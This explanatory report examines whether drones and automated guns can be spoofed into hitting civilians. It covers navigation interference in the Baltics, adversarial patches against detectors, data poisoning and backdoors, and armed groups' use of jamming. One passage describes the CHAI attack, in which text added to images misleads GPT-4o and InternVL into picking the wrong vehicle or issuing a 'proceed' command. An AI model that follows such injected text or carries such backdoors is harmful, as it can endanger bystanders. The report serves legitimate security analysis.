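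At about 23:00 on 10 November, a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus. It crossed into Poland some five minutes later, then turned back and flew north across the whole of Lithuania. Fighter jets tried and failed to shoot it down, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). Apparently the same drone then crossed Latvia and entered Estonia. It was one of four that officials detected across the region that night, and one of the warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, according to Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026). On 27 November a drone briefly entered eastern Latvia while Russia was fighting off an attack on the Leningrad region, UA.News' *Latvia sent drones into the sky due to an unidentified drone* reports.

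In December, the Estonian defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, most for only minutes, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Six came down in Estonia, including the one the Romanian jet destroyed. No stray Ukrainian drone is known to have killed or injured anyone in the Baltic states.

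### What an error of three degrees does

Over such distances, a small fault can look like a diversion. If a drone flies 1,000 km with its heading off by 3 degrees and nothing corrects it, it ends up

1,000 km × sin 3° ≈ 52 km

to one side of its target. Auvere is a little under 50 km from Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking on the night of 25 March. An uncorrected error of about 3 degrees, in the right direction, would thus be enough to account for a drone that was meant for the port and hit the power station.

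Normally, satellite navigation would correct such an error within minutes. If Russia jams the signal for the whole flight, the error goes uncorrected and the drone misses by tens of kilometres, even though no one has sent it a false position. A fault in the drone or a wrong setting could have the same result. Auvere can therefore be explained without deliberate steering, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

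BB.LV puts the site of the 23 March crash in Lithuania about 350 km from the point where the Russian region of Pskov meets Belarus. If the drone strayed roughly that far from its route, a steady heading error over 1,000 km would have to be around 20 degrees, which ordinary drift is unlikely to cause. A false position could be responsible, and so could a damaged sensor or a badly programmed route.

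### Did Russia steer the drones deliberately?

Russia certainly interferes with satellite navigation on purpose. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* points out that Russia must also have known by May that some of the drones it disrupted might land in neighbouring countries, because the March crashes had shown this. That knowledge matters for Russia's legal responsibility. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went further on 10 May, saying that investigations had proved that Russia was deliberately diverting the drones. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said much the same later that month.

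Höller called Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet. But the statement came from a government that had a strong reason to blame Russia, because its own drones had just damaged an ally's oil depot. A statement about an investigation is also much weaker evidence than the investigation's data would be.

There is better evidence that Russia has the means. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic coast, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km. It adds that researchers from Gdynia and Colorado traced interference to two coastal sites there, both beside known electronic warfare units. The interference also increases when Ukrainian drones fly toward Russian targets, but that would be expected of a purely defensive system too.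 Auvere is about 700 km from Kaliningrad, so if 450 km is the limit, those transmitters did not send the drone into the chimney, though Russia has other equipment closer to the ports.

Navigation experts have also described how Russia could turn drones west, according to BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. In their account, a drone that has lost the satellite signal searches for a new one and finds a stronger, false one. The false signal gives it a position deeper inside Russia than its real one, so it turns west to get back to its route. The mechanism is plausible, but the BBC noted that The Telegraph's report did not include a full set of technical evidence, such as signal recordings, flight paths or analysis of debris.

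Some analysts infer Russia's intent from the political effect. The Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* describes Moscow as deliberately causing the incursions in the hope that fear and confusion will weaken support for Ukraine. Russia did exploit the crashes, accusing the Baltic states of opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. But it could have done the same after an accident, so the benefit to Russia is weak evidence that it planned the incursions.

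In March, Western officials described the incidents as accidents. One Latvian officer said the drone in Krāslava had most likely gone off course or met electronic interference, so a simple fault is possible. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security analyst who has examined some of the wreckage, told the BBC he thought Russia was mainly jamming, because taking over a drone is more complicated, and noted that some of the drones had landed in random places. His article for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, calls claims of systematic redirection "likely exaggerated" and says navigation errors caused by defensive interference are more plausible in most cases.

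The numbers support him to some extent. Herem said that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia. Even if that means only 2,000, the 39 that entered Estonia are about 2%. If Russia could reliably take control of drones, it would presumably have diverted many more of them from its own burning ports. (Herem was answering a different accusation, that Ukraine uses Estonian airspace on purpose, and his figures don't exclude the possibility that Russia steered a few.)

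The pattern of reported crashes is also misleading. A drone that strays west from a route along the border lands in a NATO country and makes the news, but the BBC points out that nobody outside Russia would hear about one that strayed east and fell in an empty Russian forest. Even if drones strayed equally in both directions, it would look to people in Riga or Tallinn as if something were pushing them west.

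The best explanation for most of the incidents is therefore that the interference was defensive and that Russia knew about and tolerated its side effects. This doesn't explain every case. The BBC found no exact answer for the drones in Lithuania, and Herem said that nobody could give a substantiated reason for the drone that wandered through several countries in November.

### What attribution would need

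Investigators can usually establish whose drone it was from the serial numbers on its parts, but even that takes time. On the day of the Rēzekne strike, the Latvian Ministry of Defence said in *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* that it could not yet confirm where the drones came from. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official at the ministry, told The Times that establishing responsibility can take days and that Russia benefits from the uncertainty, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

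Finding out why the drone left its route is harder. If its memory survives, investigators could compare the positions it computed with radar tracks. If the drone was jammed, its record should show a gap in the satellite data, followed by a growing difference between the inertial estimate and the real path. If it was spoofed, its record should show it following the planned route when it was actually somewhere else. But many of these drones explode or burn, and Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so both the drone's record and the radar track may be missing.

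Even a perfect record would not establish intent, because a transmitter protecting a port and one aimed at Latvia could produce the same false signal. To tell them apart, investigators would need intercepted orders or a series of drones whose destinations were unlikely to be chance. Without such evidence, a government can say with some confidence that interference contributed to a crash, but not that someone chose the target.

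### Choosing the place is harder than causing a miss

An adversary only has to introduce a navigation error to make a drone miss. Detecting the interference doesn't prevent the miss if the drone has nothing better to navigate by.

To bring a drone down on a particular building, the adversary must know the drone's true position throughout the deception and keep the false positions consistent with its speed and turns. The adversary must also know which target the owner entered, because a drone with programmed coordinates dives when its computed position matches that target, and its true position at that moment depends on those coordinates. Kohv adds that there is very little time to do all this. A second transmitter, hills or a brief return of the genuine signal could spoil the attempt. The Texas researchers had most of the information needed because they were on board the yacht or close to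 the drone.

An adversary defending a known site has a somewhat easier task because the drone's destination is fairly obvious. But sending a drone away from a refinery still requires far less precision than sending it into a school. The RQ-170 would be a notable exception if the Iranian account is true, because its captors would have chosen where it landed.

### Navigation by camera

One way to counter false satellite signals is to navigate without satellites, as the Russian V2U, described earlier, already does. C4ISRNET describes newer Ukrainian drones with antennas that filter out spoofed signals, and with cameras and inertial instruments that hold the course when the satellite link drops. A navigation camera compares the ground below with stored images or maps. A radio transmitter can't interfere with this camera, so a drone that relies on it instead of satellites can't be misdirected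 by false satellite signals.

The drone then depends on recognising the landscape. Snow and cloud can hide it, and one stretch of forest looks much like another. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, told Resilience Media that a lost drone cannot tell a Russian forest from a Latvian one.

A camera that also looks for targets can lead a lost drone to attack the wrong one. Kairišs has suggested that this happened at Rēzekne. In his account, which Kyiv Post takes from the Latvian public broadcaster, long-range drones search for the kinds of target programmed into them, and a drone that had lost its way might have found oil tanks that looked like the ones it was supposed to hit in Russia. If so, interference brought the drone to the wrong country, and its own software then guided it accurately to the wrong depot, when it would otherwise have missed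 at random.

Kairišs infers this mainly from the claim that two drones hit the same site, which would be a remarkable coincidence if both were drifting blindly. But accounts differ on whether two did. Kyiv Post reports that two drones crashed near the depot, while Just Security reports that one exploded there and another fell in a field. If only one hit, chance becomes a much better explanation. No official investigation has confirmed the hypothesis.

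An attack in the wrong place would still be a serious possibility for any drone of this type. The adversary would only need to get the drone lost in a region that contains something similar to its target, not steer it to a chosen point. Forbidding the drone to attack outside a set area is an unreliable safeguard, because the drone judges whether it is inside that area from its own estimate of its position, which the interference has corrupted.

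## Can an automated gun be tricked into firing on civilians?

In Kwik's perimeter gun scenario, an adversary hands out ordinary-looking bags at a village market, and the pattern on the bags causes the gun to shoot the people carrying them. In a similar scenario, the software labels handbags as rifles, which draws fire away from the adversary's soldiers and toward people at the market.

No public record exists of anyone tricking an automated gun into firing on civilians. Researchers have shown many times that a printed pattern can keep software from detecting a person or a car. They have less often made software detect a particular object that wasn't there, and nobody has publicly done this to a gun. In the closest real case, in 1991, an American warship's automatic gun fired at a decoy cloud and hit another American ship. That incident involved no adversary and no image recognition.

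### Why a meaningless pattern can change the label

An image-recognition model receives a photograph as a list of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many stages to produce a score for each possible label, such as "rifle" or "bag". Training adjusts the multipliers until the right label usually gets the highest score. Training doesn't require the model to rely on the barrel and the stock, as a person would. If some texture happens to be common in the training pictures of rifles, it may raise the "rifle" score wherever it appears.

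Tiny changes can also add up. Suppose that a slight change to one pixel raises the "rifle" score by 0.0001. That is far too little to matter, but 100,000 such changes raise the score by 10, which could be enough to beat every other label. A person comparing the two pictures might not notice any difference. (A real network doesn't simply add up its pixels, but the effect is similar.)

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how small changes to a picture can fool an image-recognition model. A common model labelled a photograph of a university building a castle with 85.8% confidence. After the picture was altered, the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, although the two versions look the same to a person.

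Lohn's program could change any pixel in the image file. An adversary at a market controls only the part of the picture showing the bag, and the pattern has to work despite printing, distance, poor light and creases in the fabric. Printed patterns therefore tend to be much bolder than the invisible changes in Lohn's example.

### Hiding an object and creating a false one

The 3D-printed turtle described earlier is relevant to the market scenario because its makers chose the label "rifle" in advance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes another early example, a patch that made a model label a picture as a toaster or any other object the attacker chose. But both models were classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture. An automated gun needs a detector, which finds each object in a scene, draws a box around it and labels it.

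Much of the work on attacking detectors has aimed to hide things from them. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a pattern on a small cardboard plate. When a person held the plate in front of their body, the detector failed to detect them.

An adversary can hide a person just by pushing the detector's confidence below the level at which it reports anything. Creating a false rifle requires more, because the adversary has to raise the score of one particular label above that level in the right part of the picture.

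A pattern that hides a villager from an automated gun protects the villager. Experiments with such patterns show that detectors are fragile, but they are only indirect evidence that someone could trick a gun into firing on a crowd.

### Tests with printed patterns

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested whether a printed pattern could hide a pedestrian from an object detector. The pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a car with a camera approached from 20 metres away until it touched them. The detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when the sheet carried the pattern. The researchers caution that they could not strictly control the conditions.

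Other tests suggest that the effect fades quickly with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 phone pictures of 30 kinds of patch, taken from up to 9 metres away in varying light. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 60% close up to 85% at 9 metres. Two defences removed the patches' effect, while another tended to mistake people for patches.

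The patterns in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) were designed to be robust, but they also became less effective with distance when researchers tested them on cut-out figures. The viewing angle matters too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, in which its pattern worked consistently well from straight ahead and acceptably from 30 degrees to either side.

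In the longest-range test, Woo and Lee (2026) photographed cars from about 40 and 60 metres (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*). A pattern covering much of a car's roof cut the detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. Patterns on the ground around the car had worked best in simulation, but the roof pattern did better outdoors, so digital results are a poor guide to real scenes. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, and they tried only to hide the car, not to make the detector label it as something else.

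Raw success rates can exaggerate a patch's effect, because detectors also fail without one. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore measures the additional failures a patch causes. If a detector misses a car in 60% of pictures with a patch and 40% without it, the patch accounts for only 20 percentage points.

Software that mislabels targets is dangerous even when no adversary is trying to trick it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a video presentation from October 2020. In it, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

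### Tests on drones and cars

Patterns can also affect products whose software the attacker has never seen. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested camera drones that follow a person. These drones judge distance by the size of the box their software draws around the person. A pattern on an open umbrella made the software draw a smaller box, so the drone flew closer, as if the person were moving away.

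Xie and colleagues flew three commercial models ten times each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. Two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. In separate tests on software that the researchers knew fully, two designs brought the drone within half a metre every time, but a person carried the drone instead of flying it.

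This is good evidence that a printed pattern can change how a real drone moves. It is weaker evidence for the market scenario, because the drone was already following the person with the umbrella and did not pick out a bystander. Only one of the printed designs worked on the commercial drones, and it looked somewhat like a standing person, so it may have worked partly as an ordinary picture decoy.

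Commercial cars have been harder to fool than the laboratory results suggested. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial sign-recognition system. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide stop and speed-limit signs from four popular car models, using methods that had worked on other software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, one method worked every time on one car function, so a particular product can still be vulnerable when the average success rate is low.

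There is less evidence on making a detector mislabel an object than on hiding the object from it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested a printed pattern on a bottle, photographed from 40 to 54 centimetres away. The detector labelled the bottle a chair in one picture and a television in another. In two more pictures, with other bottles, it gave the right label but put the bounding box in the wrong place. An adversary who needed the label "rifle" could not rely on a pattern whose effect changes this much with a small change of view.

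### The closest evidence for a chosen false target

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack closer to what the market scenario requires. The researchers attacked software that lets a drone search for a vehicle from a written description. A detector first finds all the cars, then a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, checks which one fits the description. The task was to find a Santa Cruz police patrol car. When the researchers added suitable text to the picture of a black civilian sports car, the software reported that car as the police car.

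The attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 92% of the pictures the researchers had used to prepare it and in 91% of new ones. On InternVL, a model whose weights anyone can download, it worked in 92.5% of the pictures used to prepare it and in 66.5% of new ones. Without the text, GPT-4o never made the mistake, while InternVL made it in about 15% of pictures.

The researchers had edited the text into the pictures, so no drone was flying and nobody had painted a car. They did test printed signs on small robot vehicles. A robot that should have stopped behind an obstacle received the command to proceed in 88% of trials with a sign on the obstacle and in 93% with a sign beside it, compared with 4% without one. (These figures are for GPT-4o. InternVL gave the wrong command in 54% and 42% of trials, compared with 17% without a sign.)

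These signs worked because the model could read text in images. Popular Science describes a simpler case, in which researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple and the software identified it as an iPod. Burbano and colleagues note that their attack would not work on simpler recognition software, so it doesn't apply to a gun with an ordinary detector. A manufacturer that added a vision-language model to make the gun more flexible would also add this weakness. The attacker needs some knowledge of the model's task and written instructions, and a person nearby could also read the sign.

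### What the market scenario requires

The gun would shoot a villager because of a bag only if its camera recorded the bag's pattern clearly and the model assigned the label that the target profile requires. The detection would also have to satisfy the firing rule, with no other sensor contradicting the label and no person stopping the shot.

**The pattern has to be visible at range.** The printed sheet that Woo and Lee put on a car roof was about 1.2 metres long. To cover as many pixels in the same camera, a bag 30 centimetres wide would have to be four times closer, at 10 metres instead of 40. A gun with a zoom lens could record the pattern from further away, but the villager would still have to carry the bag with the patterned side facing the gun. The tests on people, at up to 9 metres in one case and 20 in another, don't show that a pattern on a bag would work from as far away as a perimeter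 gun might fire.

An odd-looking pattern wouldn't necessarily make people suspicious. Xie and colleagues showed their umbrella to 200 people in an online survey, and only 5.9% found it suspicious.

**A misleading pattern works only if it makes the model give a label that fits the gun's target profile.** If the gun fires on armed people, the software has to mistake the bag for a weapon. If it fires on anyone who crosses a line, a villager who crosses it is already a target, so the adversary only has to give people a reason to walk there. The narrower profile protects civilians better in normal use, but it also makes a misleading pattern useful to an adversary.

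The turtle and police car experiments show that an attacker can choose the label a model gives an object. Neither experiment used a military detector at long range, and the results for commercial cars show that a pattern can work badly on software it wasn't designed for. An adversary with a copy of the gun's model would have a much better chance of tricking it than one who had to guess how it worked.

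**Other sensors must not contradict the label.** In Lohn's example, a car whose camera misreads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign might still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic. A second sensor would help less with the bags, because radar or a heat sensor would correctly confirm that a person is there but might not show whether the person is carrying a rifle or a bag. A second sensor catches the error only if it measures what the camera got wrong. Nobody has publicly tested a misleading bag on a gun that combines several sensors, so the evidence on this condition is mostly reasoning.

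**The detection has to satisfy the firing rule.** Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars often remember a traffic sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To create a false sign, it is enough to succeed once. If the chance of success is p at each of n independent moments, then

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

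chance of hiding a real one = pⁿ

With p = 20% and n = 10, a false sign succeeds 89% of the time, while hiding a real one succeeds about once in ten million attempts. Wang and colleagues derived this advantage for false signs from a model of the car's memory, and their road tests covered only hiding real ones.

A gun that fires after a single detection would have the same weakness as the car. If it required ten detections in a row, the false rifle would in theory have only a one-in-ten-million chance of making it fire. The real protection would be much weaker, because successive pictures from a camera are nearly identical, and a pattern that fools the model in one will often fool it in the next. Requiring detections from different angles or several seconds apart would be a better test, but a gun that has to stop an attacker at the fence may not have that long to wait.

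**The attack works only if nobody stops the shot.** This is probably the hardest condition for the adversary to meet if the operator has a clear picture and enough time. The pattern changes the software's label, but the operator would still see a villager with a bag. If the operator acts on the label alone, or if the gun fires automatically, nobody would catch the error. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UN study, told Popular Science that soldiers who act on a system's assessment wouldn't necessarily know that it was faulty.

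If each of the five conditions had an even chance of holding once the previous ones held, all five would hold about 3% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, but the scenario quickly becomes unlikely when it depends on several conditions. An adversary could hand out a hundred bags, but they would largely succeed or fail together, because they carry the same pattern and the gun runs the same model. If the model doesn't label that pattern as a rifle, more bags won't help much. The chance of at least one success would therefore be lower than the roughly 95% expected if each bag had an independent 3% chance.

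The evidence therefore suggests that an automated gun could in principle be tricked into firing on civilians, mainly if it relies on a camera, fires quickly and has no attentive operator. It doesn't show that someone could do this with just a printer and no knowledge of the gun.

### How poisoning would change the odds

An adversary who can poison a model's training data can add a weakness instead of searching for an existing one. Kwik compares this to insurgents who secretly alter a squad's training programme so that the soldiers rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet.

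A backdoor of this kind would help the adversary meet several of the conditions at once. The trigger could be simple and large enough for the camera to record at range. The model would have learned to connect the trigger with the label the adversary wants, and might assign that label confidently enough, in picture after picture, to satisfy the firing rule. Kwik thinks that an adversary who wants a weapon both to fire on its own side and to ignore enemy soldiers might need a backdoor, because ordinary patterns are too unreliable to achieve both.

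Poisoning the camera's model would affect the other two conditions less. It doesn't change what a separate radar measures, although the attack could also affect the radar check if one model learned from both sensors and the adversary tampered with both sets of data. An operator who looks at the picture would still see a villager.

The adversary also faces a trade-off in choosing the trigger. If many civilians already carry it, the adversary doesn't have to distribute it, but the gun's developers may well come across it during testing and notice the gun behaving strangely. A rare trigger is more likely to stay hidden, but the adversary has to get it to the victims.

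Above all, the adversary has to reach the data before the developers finish the model. Lohn points out that developers often start from public data that an attacker can alter without a break-in. Kwik adds that some attackers could leave tampered data on the internet and wait for a careless developer to collect it. That would take little effort, but the attacker couldn't be sure that the data would be used to train a particular gun's model, or that later training wouldn't weaken its effect.

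Experiments such as the handwritten-digit one described earlier show that backdoors work in models. Neither Kwik nor Lohn reports a case in which someone poisoned a weapon. A backdoor would be hard to find, so the absence of known cases is only limited reassurance.

### The Jarrett and the Missouri

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It has its own radar and can search for, track and fire at targets without waiting for an operator. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode while the battleship USS Missouri shelled Iraqi positions on the island of Faylakah.

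The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that produces false radar echoes and draws missiles away from a ship. The Jarrett, two to three miles away, fired a short burst at the cloud. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship, according to GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the US Defense Department's account. Three bounced off and left dents, while one went through a thin metal wall and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

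The official account places this during an engagement in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in a false alarm later that day, after the Gloucester had left. In that version, the crew of another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and reported a likely missile. The Missouri launched chaff in response, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

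The two accounts agree that the gun was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri, but they differ on whether there was a missile. GulfLINK also says that the gun malfunctioned "for some reason". Chaff drifts with the wind, so a gun built to stop fast missiles should arguably have ignored it, which would be consistent with a fault. But the gun may equally have worked as designed and fired because the echo met its criteria, much as Salisbury's fuzes burst early without being broken. GulfLINK can't settle this, because its investigators wanted to know who might have come into contact with depleted uranium ammunition, not why the gun fired.

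The Missouri's crew meant to deceive a missile, but the Jarrett's gun, on their own side, reacted to the same false echo. No adversary set out to deceive the gun, though if TWZ's account is right, the Iraqis who blew up the oil well unknowingly started the sequence.

The gun also hit the Missouri without mistaking it for a target, because the ship lay in the line of fire behind the false target. Endangering civilians this way is easier than in the market scenario. An adversary who created a false target in front of a town would not need the software to label anyone there as a soldier, because rounds that missed the false target could land in the town. Whether they killed anyone would depend on the range, the ammunition and the direction of fire. No one has documented such an attack.

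### Automated guns now in use and on trial

Besides the Swedish Loke system described earlier, militaries use or test several automated guns against missiles and drones. The Phalanx remains in service, and in January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. In 2025, Ukrainian developers presented Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that finds and follows drones with little human involvement. The Texan company Allen Control Systems makes a similar turret, Bullfrog, which aims at drones by itself, but an operator decides whether to fire.

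A pattern printed on a bag would do little to fool a gun that finds its targets by radar, since ink doesn't change an object's position or speed. It could matter more for a turret that identifies drones by camera, but the software would have to mistake a person on the ground for a drone in the air. Even then, a limit on how low the gun can point would stop many such shots. A false target in the air is the more plausible danger for these guns, and it would put people behind or below it at risk.

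The closest thing to Kwik's turret may be one the Israeli army installed above a checkpoint in Hebron in 2022, on a street Palestinian civilians use every day. Its software can lock on to and follow a person, but a soldier operates the turret remotely. The army said it was testing the turret for crowd control with sponge-tipped bullets, stun grenades and tear gas, not live ammunition. A misleading pattern might disrupt the tracking or make the turret follow someone else, but a soldier would still have to fire.

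There is no public evidence that any of these guns selects and fires on people without an operator. The market scenario therefore depends on a gun that an army could build from existing parts but that none has openly put into service. Adversaries may also have simpler options than spoofing. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border, disabling many of them.

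## Could a militia or terrorist group carry out such an attack?

A militia could probably make some drones miss their targets by interfering with satellite navigation, especially if a state helped it. Making a weapon kill civilians in a chosen place would be much harder, and there is no public evidence that a non-state group has done it. Groups that want to kill civilians usually have simpler ways to do so.

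### Why a group might want to

Spoofing someone else's weapon is a roundabout way to kill. It makes sense mainly when the group cares whose weapon did the killing.

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) describes a fictional version of the market scenario, with turtle figurines in place of bags. An occupying army's sentry guns kill dozens of people carrying the figurines home, and public outrage forces the army to withdraw the guns. Investigators discover only weeks later that the enemy made the figurines.

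The plan works because of that delay. If the investigators had found the pattern the same evening, many townspeople would have blamed the group behind the turtles. An insurgent group competing with the army for local support would therefore have to keep its role secret. Secrecy suits a terrorist group less well, since such groups often kill to send a message and want people to know who sent it.

Forcing a weapon out of service is easier than controlling what it hits. The weapon only has to fail visibly enough for its owner to lose faith in it, even if nobody dies. A weak group would probably gain the most for its effort this way.

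### Provoking a war between states

A group might also want two states to fight each other. Nathan Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), examines how spoofing could start a war. Leys begins with the Soviet submarine B-59. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, its exhausted officers thought American ships were trying to sink them, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a nuclear strike. An autonomous weapon would have no officer on board who could refuse.

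Leys considers a crisis in which two states have stepped up military activity but neither has attacked. An adversary or a third party feeds false information to one side's autonomous weapon, and the weapon fires first. The other state can then claim self-defence, and its public is more likely to support a war if it believes it is the victim of an unlawful attack.

Leys gives the example of Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school so that an Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, attacks it. Israel would then appear to have struck first, whereas rocket fire from the school might strengthen its claim to be defending itself.

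If the radar were real, this would strictly be a lure rather than spoofing, because the Harpy would be attacking the kind of object in its target profile. The group would need no knowledge of machine learning, but the attack would work only if the deployer sent such a weapon over a populated area with permission to attack any radar it found.

The step from one false shot to a war is the weakest part of the argument. The state under fire would have to blame its rival and not a third party, and its leaders would have to choose escalation. Leys cites no case in which spoofing caused such an escalation. Stray drones helped bring down Latvia's government in 2026, but they came from a friendly country, so the episode is weak evidence of how two rivals would react. Leys also thinks rules could reduce the danger, for example by requiring autonomous weapons in some circumstances to absorb a first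 attack before firing back.

### What armed groups have done

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that Shiite militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American drones. American troops had found recordings on militants' laptops. The video was unencrypted. Pentagon officials had known about this weakness since the 1990s but had wrongly assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. There was no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight. They had only received a signal, which is much easier than sending a false one that a weapon accepts.

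In December 2015, Defense One reported a claim by a US Department of Homeland Security official that criminals on the Mexican border were spending money on jamming and spoofing the satellite navigation of small, unarmed surveillance drones.

The most extensive recent record comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the rebel group M23 and Rwandan troops captured the city of Goma in January 2025. A United Nations (2025) report by experts who monitor sanctions on the country describes heavy jamming and spoofing in and near the areas these forces held. The interference disrupted military, humanitarian and commercial flights. On 25 January, civilian and military flights had to stop while people were still trying to leave Goma. According to Bloomberg's *Rebels Plan to Occupy Mineral-Rich Congo Region, UN Experts Warn* (2025), the experts had earlier reported that the purpose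 was to keep drones from monitoring Rwandan positions.

M23 may not have operated any of this equipment itself. The experts attribute its use to Rwanda's army and note that jamming from one peninsula began a few days after Rwandan troops captured it. The next report by the UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025), again names Rwanda's army. Bujakera, Rolley and Christensen reported for Reuters that Congo's government blames both Rwanda's army and M23, but the government is at war with M23 and published few details. Rwanda has repeatedly denied backing M23, according to Semafor's *UN accuses Rwanda of using M23 to access DR Congo's minerals* (2025). The experts' account is the best available, but it shows only how a militia can benefit from a state's equipment and leaves open what a militia could do alone.

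The interference continued after the UN Security Council demanded in February 2025 that it stop. In January 2026, the crew of a Kenya Airways jet near Bujumbura, in neighbouring Burundi, received warnings that their satellite position was unreliable. Le Mandat's *UN Experts*, a summary of a later UN report, adds that several of the experts' phones showed them in Congo while they were in Bujumbura. The experts left open whether jamming or spoofing was responsible, though a wrong location suggests spoofing more than jamming. In March 2026, the deputy head of the UN mission told the Security Council about systematic jamming in Congolese cities, Africanews (2026) reported.

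One of the UN mission's drones crashed in October 2024 after jamming cut off its satellite navigation over a combat zone, according to Le Mandat. None of these accounts describes interference sending an armed drone into a civilian area. The civilians most clearly in danger were passengers on ordinary flights.

Armed groups have also attacked drones and their bases directly. According to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, M23 said it had used its own drones to destroy a military drone command centre in Kisangani, but the provincial government said that eight drones had been stopped before reaching their target. Islamic State fighters in the Sahel used rockets and mortars to break into military drone hangars and damaged several aircraft, according to Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026). The Pakistani Taliban say they have captured at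 least ten of the security forces' drones, and a Baloch separatist group says it has shot down ten, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. If the groups' own figures are roughly right, the captures also matter for spoofing, because captured equipment helped navies learn to deceive each other's mines.

Armed groups can learn quickly. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones among such groups in Myanmar to commercial parts, openly available knowledge and networks for sharing it. Spoofing could spread in a similar way, but probably more slowly, because a group can see at once whether a drone it has built flies but may never find out why an attempt to deceive an army's weapon failed.

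### RAND's tests of hidden targets

The main evidence for scepticism comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the armed forces. It examines how an enemy might hide a valuable asset from American AI systems that analyse camera images, radar images and intercepted communications.

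Researchers first trained a simple network to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did correctly 73% of the time. Then they altered the pictures to mislead it. Accuracy fell to 8% when the simulated attacker knew everything about the network, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data and had to prepare the attack on a substitute network. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so keeping the network secret gave it little protection.

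This seems alarming, but as in Lohn's example, the attack changed the picture files themselves, which an adversary outside the weapon's computer can't do.

The researchers therefore put printed patterns on a Jeep and had a drone film it from heights of up to 400 feet, or about 120 metres. They knew everything about the three detection models they were trying to fool. In digital tests, the patterns had cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they disrupted detection only at low altitude and stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer clearly distinguish them. The researchers estimated that a pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft might watch. (One model often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern.)

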